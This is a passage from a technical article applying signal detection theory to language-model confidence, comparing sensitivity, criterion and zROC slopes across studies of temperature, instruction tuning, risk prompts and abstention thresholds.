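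In the July study Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with normalised metacognitive information, a quantity based on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan:

meta-I₂r = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

*H*, the entropy, is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the signal. *I*, the mutual information, is how much the signal reduces that uncertainty. The ratio *I*/*H* is 0 if the signal gives no information about whether an answer is right, and 1 if it always shows whether the answer is right. It can be calculated without assuming bell curves or requiring a choice between two alternatives.

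With 60 of the 100 answers right, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.971 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Of the 57 answers above the threshold, 79% are right, which leaves 0.743 bits of uncertainty about each. Of the 43 below it, 35% are right, which leaves 0.933 bits. The weighted average is 0.824 bits, so knowing which side of the threshold an answer falls on removes 0.147 bits, or 15% of the original uncertainty.

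Cacioli applied the formula to the eight bins of the signal. In a finite sample even a useless signal seems to carry some information, so Cacioli shuffled the pairing of signals and marks 2,000 times and subtracted the average result. On TriviaQA at temperature 1.0, the scores were 0.300 for Llama-3-8B-Base, 0.263 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.206 for Mistral and 0.151 for Gemma. On Natural Questions the scores were lower, from 0.085 for Mistral to 0.157 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On each dataset, AUROC ranked the models in the same order as the new measure, so the new measure has not yet led to a different conclusion about which signals are better.

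Dividing by *H* does not fully remove the effect of base accuracy. If only 20 of the 100 answers are right and the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the measure falls from 0.151 to 0.135, although sensitivity has not changed. Models get far fewer rare facts right, so metacognitive information on those facts should drop slightly even if sensitivity stays the same.

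## Separating sensitivity from bias

Any table of hits and false alarms yields a sensitivity and a criterion, but that does not prove that the two numbers measure separate properties of the observer. Psychologists test whether they do by changing something that should affect only one of them and checking that the other stays the same.

### The payoff test

An experimenter can move the criterion by changing the payoffs, the rewards and penalties attached to each response. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026), in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, give the example of a person in a dark room who presses a button on seeing a faint light. If the experimenter starts penalizing missed lights, the person presses more often, and hits and false alarms both rise. In their experiment, volunteers looked for a dim striped patch. When they lost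 five points for a miss and only one for a false alarm, they reported a patch more often, whether or not it was there. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* describes a version that shifts the criterion in both directions. The images stay the same, but an unpleasant tone and a small fine follow misses in one condition and false alarms in the other.

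To lower sensitivity, the experimenter keeps the payoffs the same and makes the stimulus harder to detect, for instance by dimming the light. The two curves move closer together, so hits fall and false alarms rise. The table shows how each kind of change would affect the worked example of 100 answers under the bell-curve model.

| | d′ | c | H | F | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.20 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
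| Heavier penalty for errors | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Weaker evidence | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

The penalty lowers both the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, which moves the observer along the same ROC curve, whereas weaker evidence lowers *H* and raises *F*, which puts the observer on a lower curve.

People pass the payoff test only approximately. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two squares held more dots. On some trials, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. People favoured the side worth more points, but their median criterion was only 0.19 to 0.30 from neutral, whereas a distance of 0.67 to 0.74 would have earned the most points. Their sensitivity also fell a little. In Zheng and colleagues' model, a shifted criterion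 varies from trial to trial, which adds noise. A small change in d′ alongside a large change in *c* is therefore no reason to abandon the distinction between sensitivity and bias for language models.

### Temperature as the payoff

Cacioli's March study tested whether temperature could take the place of the payoff. Temperature changes how the program uses a model's token scores but not the scores themselves, much as a payoff changes how people respond to a sensation but not the sensation itself. Cacioli therefore predicted, before collecting any data, that the AUROC would stay constant to within 0.016 between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, while the criterion would move steadily.

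The prediction failed because AUROC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 across the three models and two question sets as temperature increased from 0.1 to 2.0. The criterion also moved, from as low as −2.88 to as high as −1.40, and accuracy fell. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy on TriviaQA, for example, dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%. The estimates below are for TriviaQA and predate the scoring correction.

| Model | AUROC at 0.1 | AUROC at 2.0 | d_a at 0.1 | d_a at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
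|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | 1.43 | 1.50 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | 1.86 | 2.15 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.857 | 1.03 | 1.57 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

The analogy fails because temperature changes the answer itself, whereas the penalty for a miss in the dark room doesn't change how bright the light is. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05 at temperature 1. At 0.1 the program almost never picks Sydney, and at 2 it picks Sydney about 19% of the time. These extra errors occur even though the model gave the right answer a higher probability, and their low probability makes them easy to detect. Accuracy can therefore fall while the AUROC rises, without any change in the model's knowledge.

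Temperature also changes the spread of the signal, which is Cacioli's main explanation for the higher AUROC. A less certain answer that beats its only rival by 2 to 1 at temperature 1 has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 0.1, almost the same as Canberra's. At temperature 2, its probability is 0.59 and Canberra's is 0.81. Spreading out the probabilities keeps the answers in the same order, so it can change the AUROC only when a researcher sorts the signal into bins and treats all the answers in one bin as tied.

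The shift in criterion is also hard to interpret as a change of policy. Nobody asked the models to accept or decline answers, so *c* depends on where the study's fixed bin boundaries lie relative to the two curves. A value near −2.88 means that almost every answer passes, right or wrong. If higher temperatures lower the log-probabilities, more answers fall below a fixed boundary, and *c* rises as it would under a stricter threshold. The measured criterion was most lenient at low temperature, which Cacioli had likened to conservative responding.

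The July reanalysis, which used corrected marks, also casts doubt on the gain in sensitivity. Cacioli found that normalised metacognitive information varied by only 0.009 for Mistral, 0.016 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.027 for Gemma between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. Only Llama-3-8B-Base varied substantially, by 0.103, or about a third of its value at temperature 1.0. Its signal became more informative as its accuracy fell.

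Some of the March result may come from the binning. At temperature 1.0, with the old marks, the March study reports an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral and the July study reports 0.855, a gap as large as Mistral's temperature effect. The figures are 0.773 and 0.831 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 0.836 and 0.839 for Llama-3-8B-Base. The temperature effect therefore still appears in Llama-3-8B-Base, the one original model whose AUROC barely depends on the method. Ties among bunched answers would explain the pattern, but Cacioli's March check found the AUROC stable under both kinds of binning, so the cause remains uncertain.

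The March study still suggests temperature tuning as a remedy for an instruction-tuned model whose criterion is too lenient, even though its own results are evidence against this. A developer who moves a threshold on the log-probability changes which answers get through without changing the answers themselves.

### Instruction tuning as a criterion shift

The same March data include a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On TriviaQA at temperature 1.0, Llama-3-8B-Base had a d_a of 1.45 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 1.39. Their criteria were further apart, at −1.92 and −2.40. Cacioli concludes that instruction tuning mostly makes the response policy more lenient and has little effect on how well the signal separates right from wrong answers.

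That comparison predates the scoring correction. On the corrected marks, the d_a values are 1.47 and 1.35, so the sensitivities are still fairly close, but the July study does not re-estimate the criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that Cacioli's criterion is measured on each model's own confidence scale, a problem that better marks cannot solve. A difference of 0.48 between two models' criteria may therefore reflect how their log-probabilities are spread rather than a difference in willingness to answer.

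Studies disagree about the effect of later training stages. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four open models on multiple-choice questions at successive stages. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, raised overconfidence by 9 percentage points on average and left accuracy almost unchanged. After Moon rescaled the probabilities, the AUROC differed by at most 0.016 between stages, so the effect looks like a change in bias.

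Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found changes in sensitivity instead. Six base models and their fully trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The later training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, with a drop in 14 of 18 comparisons. It had the opposite effect on judgments of whether negated statements were true, where it corrected the poor answers of several base models. Both tasks involve type 1 judgments, so the results provide little direct evidence about self-monitoring, but they rule out a general rule that later training affects only the criterion.

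### Asking for caution

In Cacioli's test, a cautious system prompt changed sensitivity more than it changed the criterion, though a system prompt seems a more natural way to move the criterion. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's question. Cacioli gave the two instruct models one prompt that encouraged liberal answering and another that encouraged caution. The cautious prompt made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse 10.6% of the questions and Mistral 8.0%. It moved *c* by only 0.01 to 0.11, towards leniency, and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25.

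Cacioli suggests that the prompt disrupted the models' processing. Selection could produce the same result if the models refused mainly the questions on which their signal was weakest. That would remove the errors that were easiest to detect and leave answers that were harder to separate. Either way, the prompt was not a clean payoff manipulation. These figures are also based on the old marks.

### Raising the stakes

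Servajean and Servajean (2026) follow the human experiment more closely in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They had three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, sort sentences into two classes. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative in task A, whether it came from speech or writing in task B, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it in task C. For every estimate, they gave each model 20,000 sentences in task A and 10,000 in each of the other tasks, with one sentence per conversation. The prompt attached a high risk to one response, to the other, or to neither.

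Unlike temperature, the risk prompt changes neither the sentence nor the correct classification. If the model takes the risk into account, it should require more evidence before giving the risky response. With the two responses labelled S1 and S2, *c* should fall when S1 is risky and rise when S2 is.

| Task | Model | c, S1 risky | c, no risk stated | c, S2 risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
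| A | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| A | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| B | GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| B | Mistral-Medium-2508 | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| C | GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| C | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| C | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 moved in the right direction every time, and its two risky conditions were 1.56 to 2.21 apart, compared with 0.18 to 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.42 to 0.55 for Mistral. Two of the smaller steps were not significant: Mistral's between no stated risk and a risky S2 in task B, and DeepSeek's between a risky S1 and no stated risk in task C. GPT-5 ran with its default reasoning and DeepSeek with reasoning switched off, which may account for part of the difference.

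GPT-5's shifts in *c* have large practical effects. Its d′ in task B was about 2.3 without a risk prompt. At that sensitivity, moving *c* from −0.13 to −1.21 cuts the risky error, answering S1 to an S2 sentence, from about 10% of S2 sentences to about 1%. It also raises the opposite error, answering S2 to an S1 sentence, from about 15% of S1 sentences to about 52%.

Sensitivity was mostly stable across risk conditions. Of 27 comparisons of d′ between conditions, 19 showed no significant difference and 4 showed differences too small or uncertain to matter in practice. The other four showed clear differences, three in GPT-5 (18%, 37% and 41%) and one in DeepSeek (13%). Dividing *c* by d′ to account for these differences did not change the pattern of criterion shifts. The payoff test therefore works about as well on these models as on people, although GPT-5 in task C is the weakest case.

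Telling an observer how common a signal is should also move the criterion but not sensitivity. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the German texts were AI-written. On average, the criterion moved by 1.19, while d′ changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons, the criterion did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. The base models made only 6% to 51% of the adjustment an ideal observer would make, while five of the six fully trained versions overshot it.

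### Stakes and the decision to abstain

Servajean and Servajean's models had to choose one of two answers and could not respond "I don't know". Moon applied the stakes to the decision to abstain, testing 12 versions of four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated threshold, such as 0.75.

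The models' abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points when the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher threshold should have made them abstain more. Moon then added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but with it in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by only −0.8 points. Abstention rates above 90% have little room to rise, but four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in this format, and their rates increased by at most 3.4 points.

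The added line acted like a strict criterion. The models gave few answers, but 81% to 84% of them were right, compared with 35% to 61% when they had to answer everything. However, the models did not follow the numerical threshold. Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the number did. A request for brevity lowered abstention to 9%, and permission to abstain with no threshold raised it to 55%.

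GPT-5 mini is similarly insensitive to penalties in *I-CALM* (2026). When the prompt set scores of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, 41.8% of the answers the model gave were wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% certainty, barely changed this error rate (42.5%). Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points lowered it to 28.5%, but the model still answered some questions even though abstaining always scored higher.

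A model that shifts its criterion a lot in a sorting task may therefore not adjust its refusals to the consequences of an error. These studies differ in both task and model, so we cannot tell from them which difference matters more.

### What each diagnosis calls for

A developer whose system gives too many wrong answers first has to find out whether the problem is sensitivity or bias, and counting refusals is not enough. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of questions right, got 26% wrong and declined the rest, which fits either diagnosis. Suppose it would have got 24% right without declining, about the same as o4-mini. Then, per 100 questions, it gave 22 of its 24 right answers and 26 of its 76 wrong ones, so d′ is 1.8. If it would have got 40% right, it gave 22 of its 40 right answers and 26 of its 60 wrong ones, and d′ is only 0.3. The developer has to grade the answers the model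 withheld to know which case is true.

Those marks also have to be reliable. In March, Cacioli found that Mistral had a higher d_a than Llama-3-8B-Instruct (1.97 against 1.39) and a more lenient criterion, and concluded that Mistral needed a different criterion rather than more capability. In the July analysis, Mistral has the lower d_a (1.12 against 1.35), so that conclusion no longer follows.

A misplaced criterion can be corrected by moving it, and the direction depends on the model. Dong and colleagues describe two models with almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models separated the cases about equally well, so Gemma-2-9b should call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less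 often.

Dong and colleagues also deliberately moved the criterion. They shifted the internal activations of four models towards acting, then trained each original model to imitate its shifted copy. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by one to five points, with no significant change in sensitivity. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose where a model had started too cautious, and mostly fell or stayed level where it had started too ready to act. A simpler method may be enough, since in a related test, adding a constant to the score of one answer word did as well as shifting the activations alone in 19 of 20 cases. They chose the constant using fifty labelled examples.

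For factual questions, a developer can apply the threshold outside the model. Moon did this with a recalibrated P(True), and the models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The same models had not followed these thresholds when they were stated in the prompt. Choosing the threshold, which depends on how bad errors are compared with refusals, is a separate problem.

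Raising low sensitivity requires a better signal or more knowledge. When Dong and colleagues trained the same four models on correct labels, sensitivity rose in all of them and accuracy increased by 17 to 24 points, a much larger gain than from moving the criterion. But the gain did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks, while the criterion shift did.

When a model already holds the information, a better signal is enough to raise sensitivity, and the model does not need to learn anything new. In Laubrock's authorship task, many of the models' answers had a d′ near or below zero, but linear probes on the models' hidden states reached median d′ values of 1.35 to 3.70, depending on the type of text. Changing the threshold on the answers could not have closed that gap.

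Cacioli recommends better training for science and technology, where the March study found the lowest sensitivity. A low d_a for log-probability does not by itself show that the model needs this training, because another signal might separate the same correct and incorrect answers well. A developer can test this by training a probe on answers from that subject marked correct or incorrect. If the probe also fails on new questions, the model is more likely to lack the knowledge, and further training or a search tool is the more promising remedy.

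## What the zROC slope shows

The formula d′ = z(H) − z(F) assumes that the error signal varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones. If the two spreads differ, d′ changes when a developer moves the threshold, even though the signal stays the same. The zROC slope measures the ratio of the two spreads. The slope matters for abstention because two signals with the same AUROC but different slopes can miss different shares of errors at a strict threshold.

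Psychologists have measured this slope in human memory for decades and usually find a value near 0.8. Cacioli's two studies of language models report different slopes for the same answers, and the difference is large enough to reverse how the slope would be interpreted.

### From two normal curves to a straight line

Suppose that the error signal follows a normal curve with mean μ_R and standard deviation σ_R for right answers, and another with mean μ_W and standard deviation σ_W for wrong answers. At a threshold *t*,

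H = Φ[(μ_R − t) / σ_R]

F = Φ[(μ_W − t) / σ_W]

where Φ turns a z-score into a proportion, the reverse of what *z* does. Applying *z* to both sides removes Φ:

z(H) = (μ_R − t) / σ_R

z(F) = (μ_W − t) / σ_W

The equation for z(F) gives t = μ_W − σ_W·z(F). Putting that into the equation for z(H) gives

z(H) = (μ_R − μ_W) / σ_R + (σ_W / σ_R)·z(F)

In the Gaussian model, the zROC is a straight line. Its slope, *s*, is the standard deviation of wrong-answer evidence divided by that of right-answer evidence (σ_R), and its intercept is the distance between the two means in units of σ_R. A slope of 1 means the two kinds of evidence vary equally, a slope below 1 means right-answer evidence varies more, and a slope above 1 means it varies less.

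The slope *s* is the ratio of the spreads on a scale where both curves are normal. The raw log-probability scale is not such a scale, because an average log-probability can never exceed zero and so cannot follow a normal curve exactly. But the ROC depends only on the order of the answers, so the derivation requires only that some order-preserving change of scale would make both curves normal.

### A sensitivity index for unequal spreads

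When the spreads differ, Wixted recommends d_a or the area under the ROC in place of d′. The index d_a divides the distance between the means by an average of the two spreads (the root mean square):

d_a = (μ_R − μ_W) / √[(σ_R² + σ_W²) / 2] = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

The last bracket is the intercept of the line, so d_a is the same at every threshold. If *s* is 1, it equals d′.

The area follows from the same quantities. If a researcher draws one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the difference between their signals has a mean of μ_R − μ_W and a variance of σ_R² + σ_W². The probability that the right answer has the higher signal is therefore

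AUROC = Φ(d_a / √2)

For example, a signal with an intercept of 1.2 and a slope of 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.83. The table shows three thresholds on its curve. The last column uses the d_a formula as printed in Cacioli's March study, with the slope multiplying z(H) instead of z(F).

| F | H | d′ | d_a | d_a as printed in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.46 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
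| 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.85 |

A developer who relied on d′ would conclude that the signal got worse as the threshold became more lenient. The March study's formula for d_a exaggerates the same error. The formula would be correct if *s* were the inverse ratio, but the study defines *s* as the spread of noise over the spread of signal. The July study gives the standard form. The March mistake may be only in the printed formula, because one of that study's estimates for Mistral (1.45 to 1.59, from equal-count bins) is consistent with the 1.48 that Cacioli obtained in July from the same marks.

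### Slopes near 0.8 in human memory

A typical recognition-memory experiment is like the face test but uses words. People rate each word from "sure new" to "sure old", often on a six-point scale. Each boundary between ratings serves as a threshold, so six ratings give five points on the ROC. Old words correspond to right answers and new words to wrong ones, so the slope is the spread of new words divided by the spread of old words.

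In *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, Spanton and Berry (2020) put the usual slope close to 0.8, which means that memory strength varies about 1.25 times as much among old words as among new ones. Slopes below 1 also occur in perception. The median slope was 0.86 in a detection experiment from *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of confidence in visual judgments.

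A slope above 1 is unusual in people, but it does occur. Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023), in *Greater target or lure variability?*, cite a short-term memory task and an eyewitness experiment in which the new items varied more than the old ones, which produces such a slope.

One possible objection is that the slope comes from averaging. In *Separating Mnemonic Process From Participant and Item Effects*, Pratte, Rouder and Morey (2010) illustrate this with an imagined test in which half the words are easy, with a d′ of 3, and half are hard, with a d′ of 1. Within each half, old and new words have equal spreads, so the slope is 1. Pooling the halves makes the distribution of old words wider, and the usual model then gives it a spread of 1.39, and so a slope of 0.72.

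Pratte and colleagues then tested 97 people on 480 words and fitted a model that gave each person and each word its own average strength. The estimated spread of old words was still 1.36, so averaging does not explain the human result. Averaging could still explain the result for language models, because TriviaQA and Natural Questions also mix easy and hard questions, and Cacioli pools them all to compute the main slopes.

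### Explanations for the human slope

Psychologists have three main explanations for the wider spread of old items, and they predict lines of slightly different shapes.

The variable-encoding account rests on the fact that people study some words better than others. Each word has some baseline strength, and studying adds an amount that varies from word to word. If the two quantities are independent and normally distributed, their sum is also normally distributed, so the zROC stays straight. With a baseline spread of 1, the added strength needs a spread of 0.75 to bring the total spread to 1.25, because √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25.

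Direct tests have not supported this account. Spanton and Berry tried three ways to make encoding more variable: varying how long each word stayed on the screen, distracting people at irregular intervals, and choosing words whose everyday frequency varied more. None of these increased the estimated spread of the old items. In the word-frequency experiment, the spread was 1.41 with low variation and 1.43 with high variation. However, the manipulations had only weak effects on memory, so the experiments do not refute the account either.

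Average strength did predict the spread. People with a larger distance between their old and new distributions also had more variable strengths for old items, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.84. Spanton and Berry (2022), in *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength*, then manipulated strength by giving people a distracting task during study in some conditions. The spread increased with average strength, so 0.8 is a typical slope rather than a constant of human memory.

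The mixture account divides old items into those that received full attention and those that did not:

H = λ·Φ(d_A − c) + (1 − λ)·Φ(d_B − c)

Here λ is the share of items that received full attention, d_A and d_B are the average strengths of the attended and unattended items, and *c* is the threshold, measured from the mean of the new items. Each group has the same spread as the new items, but their combined spread is larger because their means differ. The combined distribution is not normal, so the zROC bends. With 60% of items attended, a d_A of 2 and a d_B of 0, the zROC is a gentle S-shape, flattest near the middle.

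In the recollection account, people either recall the moment of studying an item, in which case they are sure of it, or fall back on a feeling of familiarity:

H = R + (1 − R)·Φ(d′ − c)

*R* is the probability of recollection, and the familiarity distributions have equal spread. Recollected items stay above even a strict threshold, which raises the left end of the zROC and bends it into a slight U-shape. When *R* = 0, the zROC is a straight line with a slope of 1.

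On ordinary tests, these curves are very hard to tell apart. Yonelinas (1999), in *Recognition Memory ROCs and the Dual-Process Signal-Detection Model*, fitted two of the models to four experiments by Murray Glanzer and colleagues. The recollection model accounted for 99.91% of the variance, and the model with two normal curves of unequal spread accounted for 99.97%. Spanton and Berry compared all three accounts and found that none was clearly better. *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* treats the unequal-spread and recollection models as alternative descriptions of the same data.

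Harder tests separate them better. In *Word Frequency and Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves in Recognition Memory* (Arndt and Reder, 2002), people who had studied "books" had to reject "book". Familiarity helps little here, and the zROC line was clearly U-shaped, but it was straight when the same people only had to reject entirely new words. Yonelinas cites similar bends from tests of which words had appeared together, and reports that people with amnesia, who are thought to rely on familiarity, produce symmetrical ROCs. These results favour some role for recollection, at least on tests where familiarity fails.

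A straight line is weaker evidence for two normal curves than it may seem, because a little noise could straighten a line that recollection had bent. Yonelinas cites earlier work in which random responses on as few as 5% of trials bent the line the opposite way, into an inverted U. Marking errors could have a similar effect in a language model, because when a right answer with a strong signal is marked wrong, strict thresholds look less selective than they are.

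### Rare words and rare facts

People remember rare words from a study list better than common ones, and their zROC slopes are lower for rare words. Arndt and Reder compared nouns that occur fewer than 4 times per million words with nouns that occur more than 24 times. The slope was 0.64 for the rare nouns and 0.77 for the common ones, in line with earlier experiments. The intercepts were 1.01 and 0.64, so d_a was about 1.20 for the rare nouns and 0.72 for the common ones.

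Both the recollection account and the link between strength and variability can explain this. Arndt and Reder estimated that people recollected 45% of the rare nouns and 30% of the common ones. But the rare nouns were also stronger in memory on average, and memory strength tends to vary more among stronger items.

Rarity helped the people in these experiments remember which words were on a list, whereas a language model is usually worse on rare facts. If evidence also varies less in models when it is weaker, the evidence for right answers would vary less for rare facts than for common ones, and the slope would be higher for rare facts, the reverse of the word-frequency result. This is only an analogy, and Cacioli's studies do not test it because they do not sort questions by rarity.

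The comparison is also limited because recognising an old word is a type 1 judgment, while the models' slopes come from type 2 data. And unlike the new words in a memory test, a model's wrong answers were already probable under that model.

### The measured slopes of language models

Cacioli's March study estimated *s* both by regression, which fits a straight line to the zROC points, and by maximum likelihood, which finds the pair of normal curves that makes the observed counts most probable. The July study used regression on differently binned data, both before and after it corrected the marks. All values below are for a temperature of 1.0.

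| Questions | Model | March, regression | March, maximum likelihood | July, old marks | July, corrected marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | – | – | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
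| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Natural Questions | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | – | – | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Cacioli's March conclusions are based on the regression column. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and Cacioli inferred that right answers always vary more than wrong ones. The proposed reason, which resembles variable encoding, is that a model knows some facts very well and others only barely, so its right answers range from very probable to improbable, while its wrong answers cluster in between. Cacioli also suggested that instruction tuning exaggerates this pattern, because the two instruct models had lower slopes than people usually do.

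The other columns contradict much of this. Llama-3-8B-Base has a slope above 1 in all of them, meaning its wrong answers vary more than its right ones. Its slope on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 in the March regression to 1.18 in July with the old marks still in use, so the scoring correction cannot have caused the change. Within the March study, maximum likelihood gave a slope of 1.17 for the same binned answers. The instruct models are also not clearly more extreme than people, since their slopes on corrected marks run from 0.78 to 1.18.

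Correcting the marks changed no slope by more than 0.05 on TriviaQA, but it raised Mistral's slope from 0.64 to 0.87 on Natural Questions.

The order of the models is much more stable than their slopes. In all four columns and on both question sets, Mistral has the lowest slope of the three original models, followed by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then Llama-3-8B-Base. These eight analyses use only two sets of answers, so they are not independent, but they make it likely that the instruct version of Llama has a lower slope than its base version. A single pair of models is not enough to attribute that difference to instruction tuning in general.

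### How binning and fitting move the slope

If both distributions were exactly normal, every threshold would give a point on the same line, and the choice of bins would affect only the precision of the slope. The choice of bins can change the slope systematically if the zROC is curved, or if some of the points are based on very few answers.

Most answers have log-probabilities near the top of the range, so many of the lower equal-width bins in the March study are almost empty. The boundaries between these bins give points at the far end of the zROC, where almost every answer passes and a small change in the proportion passing changes *z* a lot. Suppose a model has 2,500 right answers. With the correction that Cacioli used to avoid infinite z-scores, z(H) is 3.54 if no right answer falls below the boundary and 3.24 if one does. Near the middle of the distribution, about 300 answers would have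 to cross the boundary to change z(H) by that much.

Ordinary regression gives every point equal weight, whether it depends on one answer or hundreds. Points at the ends of the line also have the most leverage over its slope. Maximum likelihood fits the counts, so an almost empty bin has little influence.

The results fit this explanation. In five of the six cases, the March maximum-likelihood slopes are closer to the July slopes on the old marks than the March regression slopes are. In the sixth, Mistral on TriviaQA, both March methods gave 0.57 and the July analysis gave 0.81. Mistral's answers were the most tightly bunched, and a better method of fitting cannot recover differences among answers that share a bin.

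On TriviaQA, the gap between the two methods was largest for the base model, at 0.39, compared with 0.25 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and none for Mistral. In March, Cacioli had instead described closer agreement for the base model and attributed the gap to the instruct models' evidence departing from normal curves. Such departures may still contribute, but they do not distinguish the instruct models from the base model.

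Temperature adds to the problem because it moves answers between fixed bins. In the March regressions on TriviaQA, the zROC slope for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.52 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.65 at 2.0, which Cacioli interpreted as a change in the shape of the evidence. But low temperatures also crowd answers into the top bins, so more of the points depend on a few answers. Repeating the analysis with equal-count bins at each temperature would help separate the two explanations.

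The July study's equal-count bins avoid nearly empty bins at a temperature of 1.0. Cacioli concludes that the zROCs support the normal-curve model because straight lines fitted all of them with an R² (the share of variance the line explains) between 0.988 and 1.000. This evidence is weak because H and F both rise as the threshold falls, so even a bent zROC gives a high R².

The recollection equation can produce a curved zROC that a straight line still fits with a high R². With *R* at 0.3, a d′ of 0.5 and seven thresholds that give false-alarm rates from 0.05 to 0.90, the best straight line has a slope of 0.77 and an R² of 0.989. Yet the slope between neighbouring points rises from 0.45 at the strict end to 0.92 at the lenient end. A researcher who had only strict thresholds would report a much lower slope than one who had only lenient thresholds, and neither could tell from R² that the zROC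 was curved.

### Checking d_a against the area

A simple way to test a fitted model is to compare the area that d_a implies, AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2), with the area measured directly under the points. The table shows this comparison for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.0.

| Study | Model | d_a | AUROC implied by d_a | AUROC measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
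| March | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.97 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| March | Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| July, corrected marks | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| July, corrected marks | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| July, corrected marks | Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.47 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| July, corrected marks | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Mistral fails the test badly in March. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between the implied and measured areas, because even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for d_a, 1.74, implies an area of 0.89. Mistral had the best signal of the three models by d_a but the worst by measured area.

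Both March numbers are probably wrong. Cacioli measured the area by joining the points with straight segments, which cut off part of the area under a curved ROC. The loss is small when there are many well-spaced points and large when most answers share a few bins. For example, a signal with a d′ of 1.5 and equal spreads has a true area of 0.86, but if half the wrong answers pass the only useful boundary, the segments give an area of 0.72. The July study's 0.855 for Mistral on the old marks lies between the two March figures, but this account does not explain why the area stayed stable in Cacioli's March binning check.

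In July, every implied area is within 0.01 of the measured one. This is good evidence that d_a and the AUROC describe the same curve, but little evidence that the slope is right. The area depends on the overall separation of the two distributions, and quite different slopes can produce the same separation. The March figures for Llama-3-8B-Base also nearly agree, even though that study reports slopes of both 0.78 and 1.17 for the model.

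### How far to trust a slope

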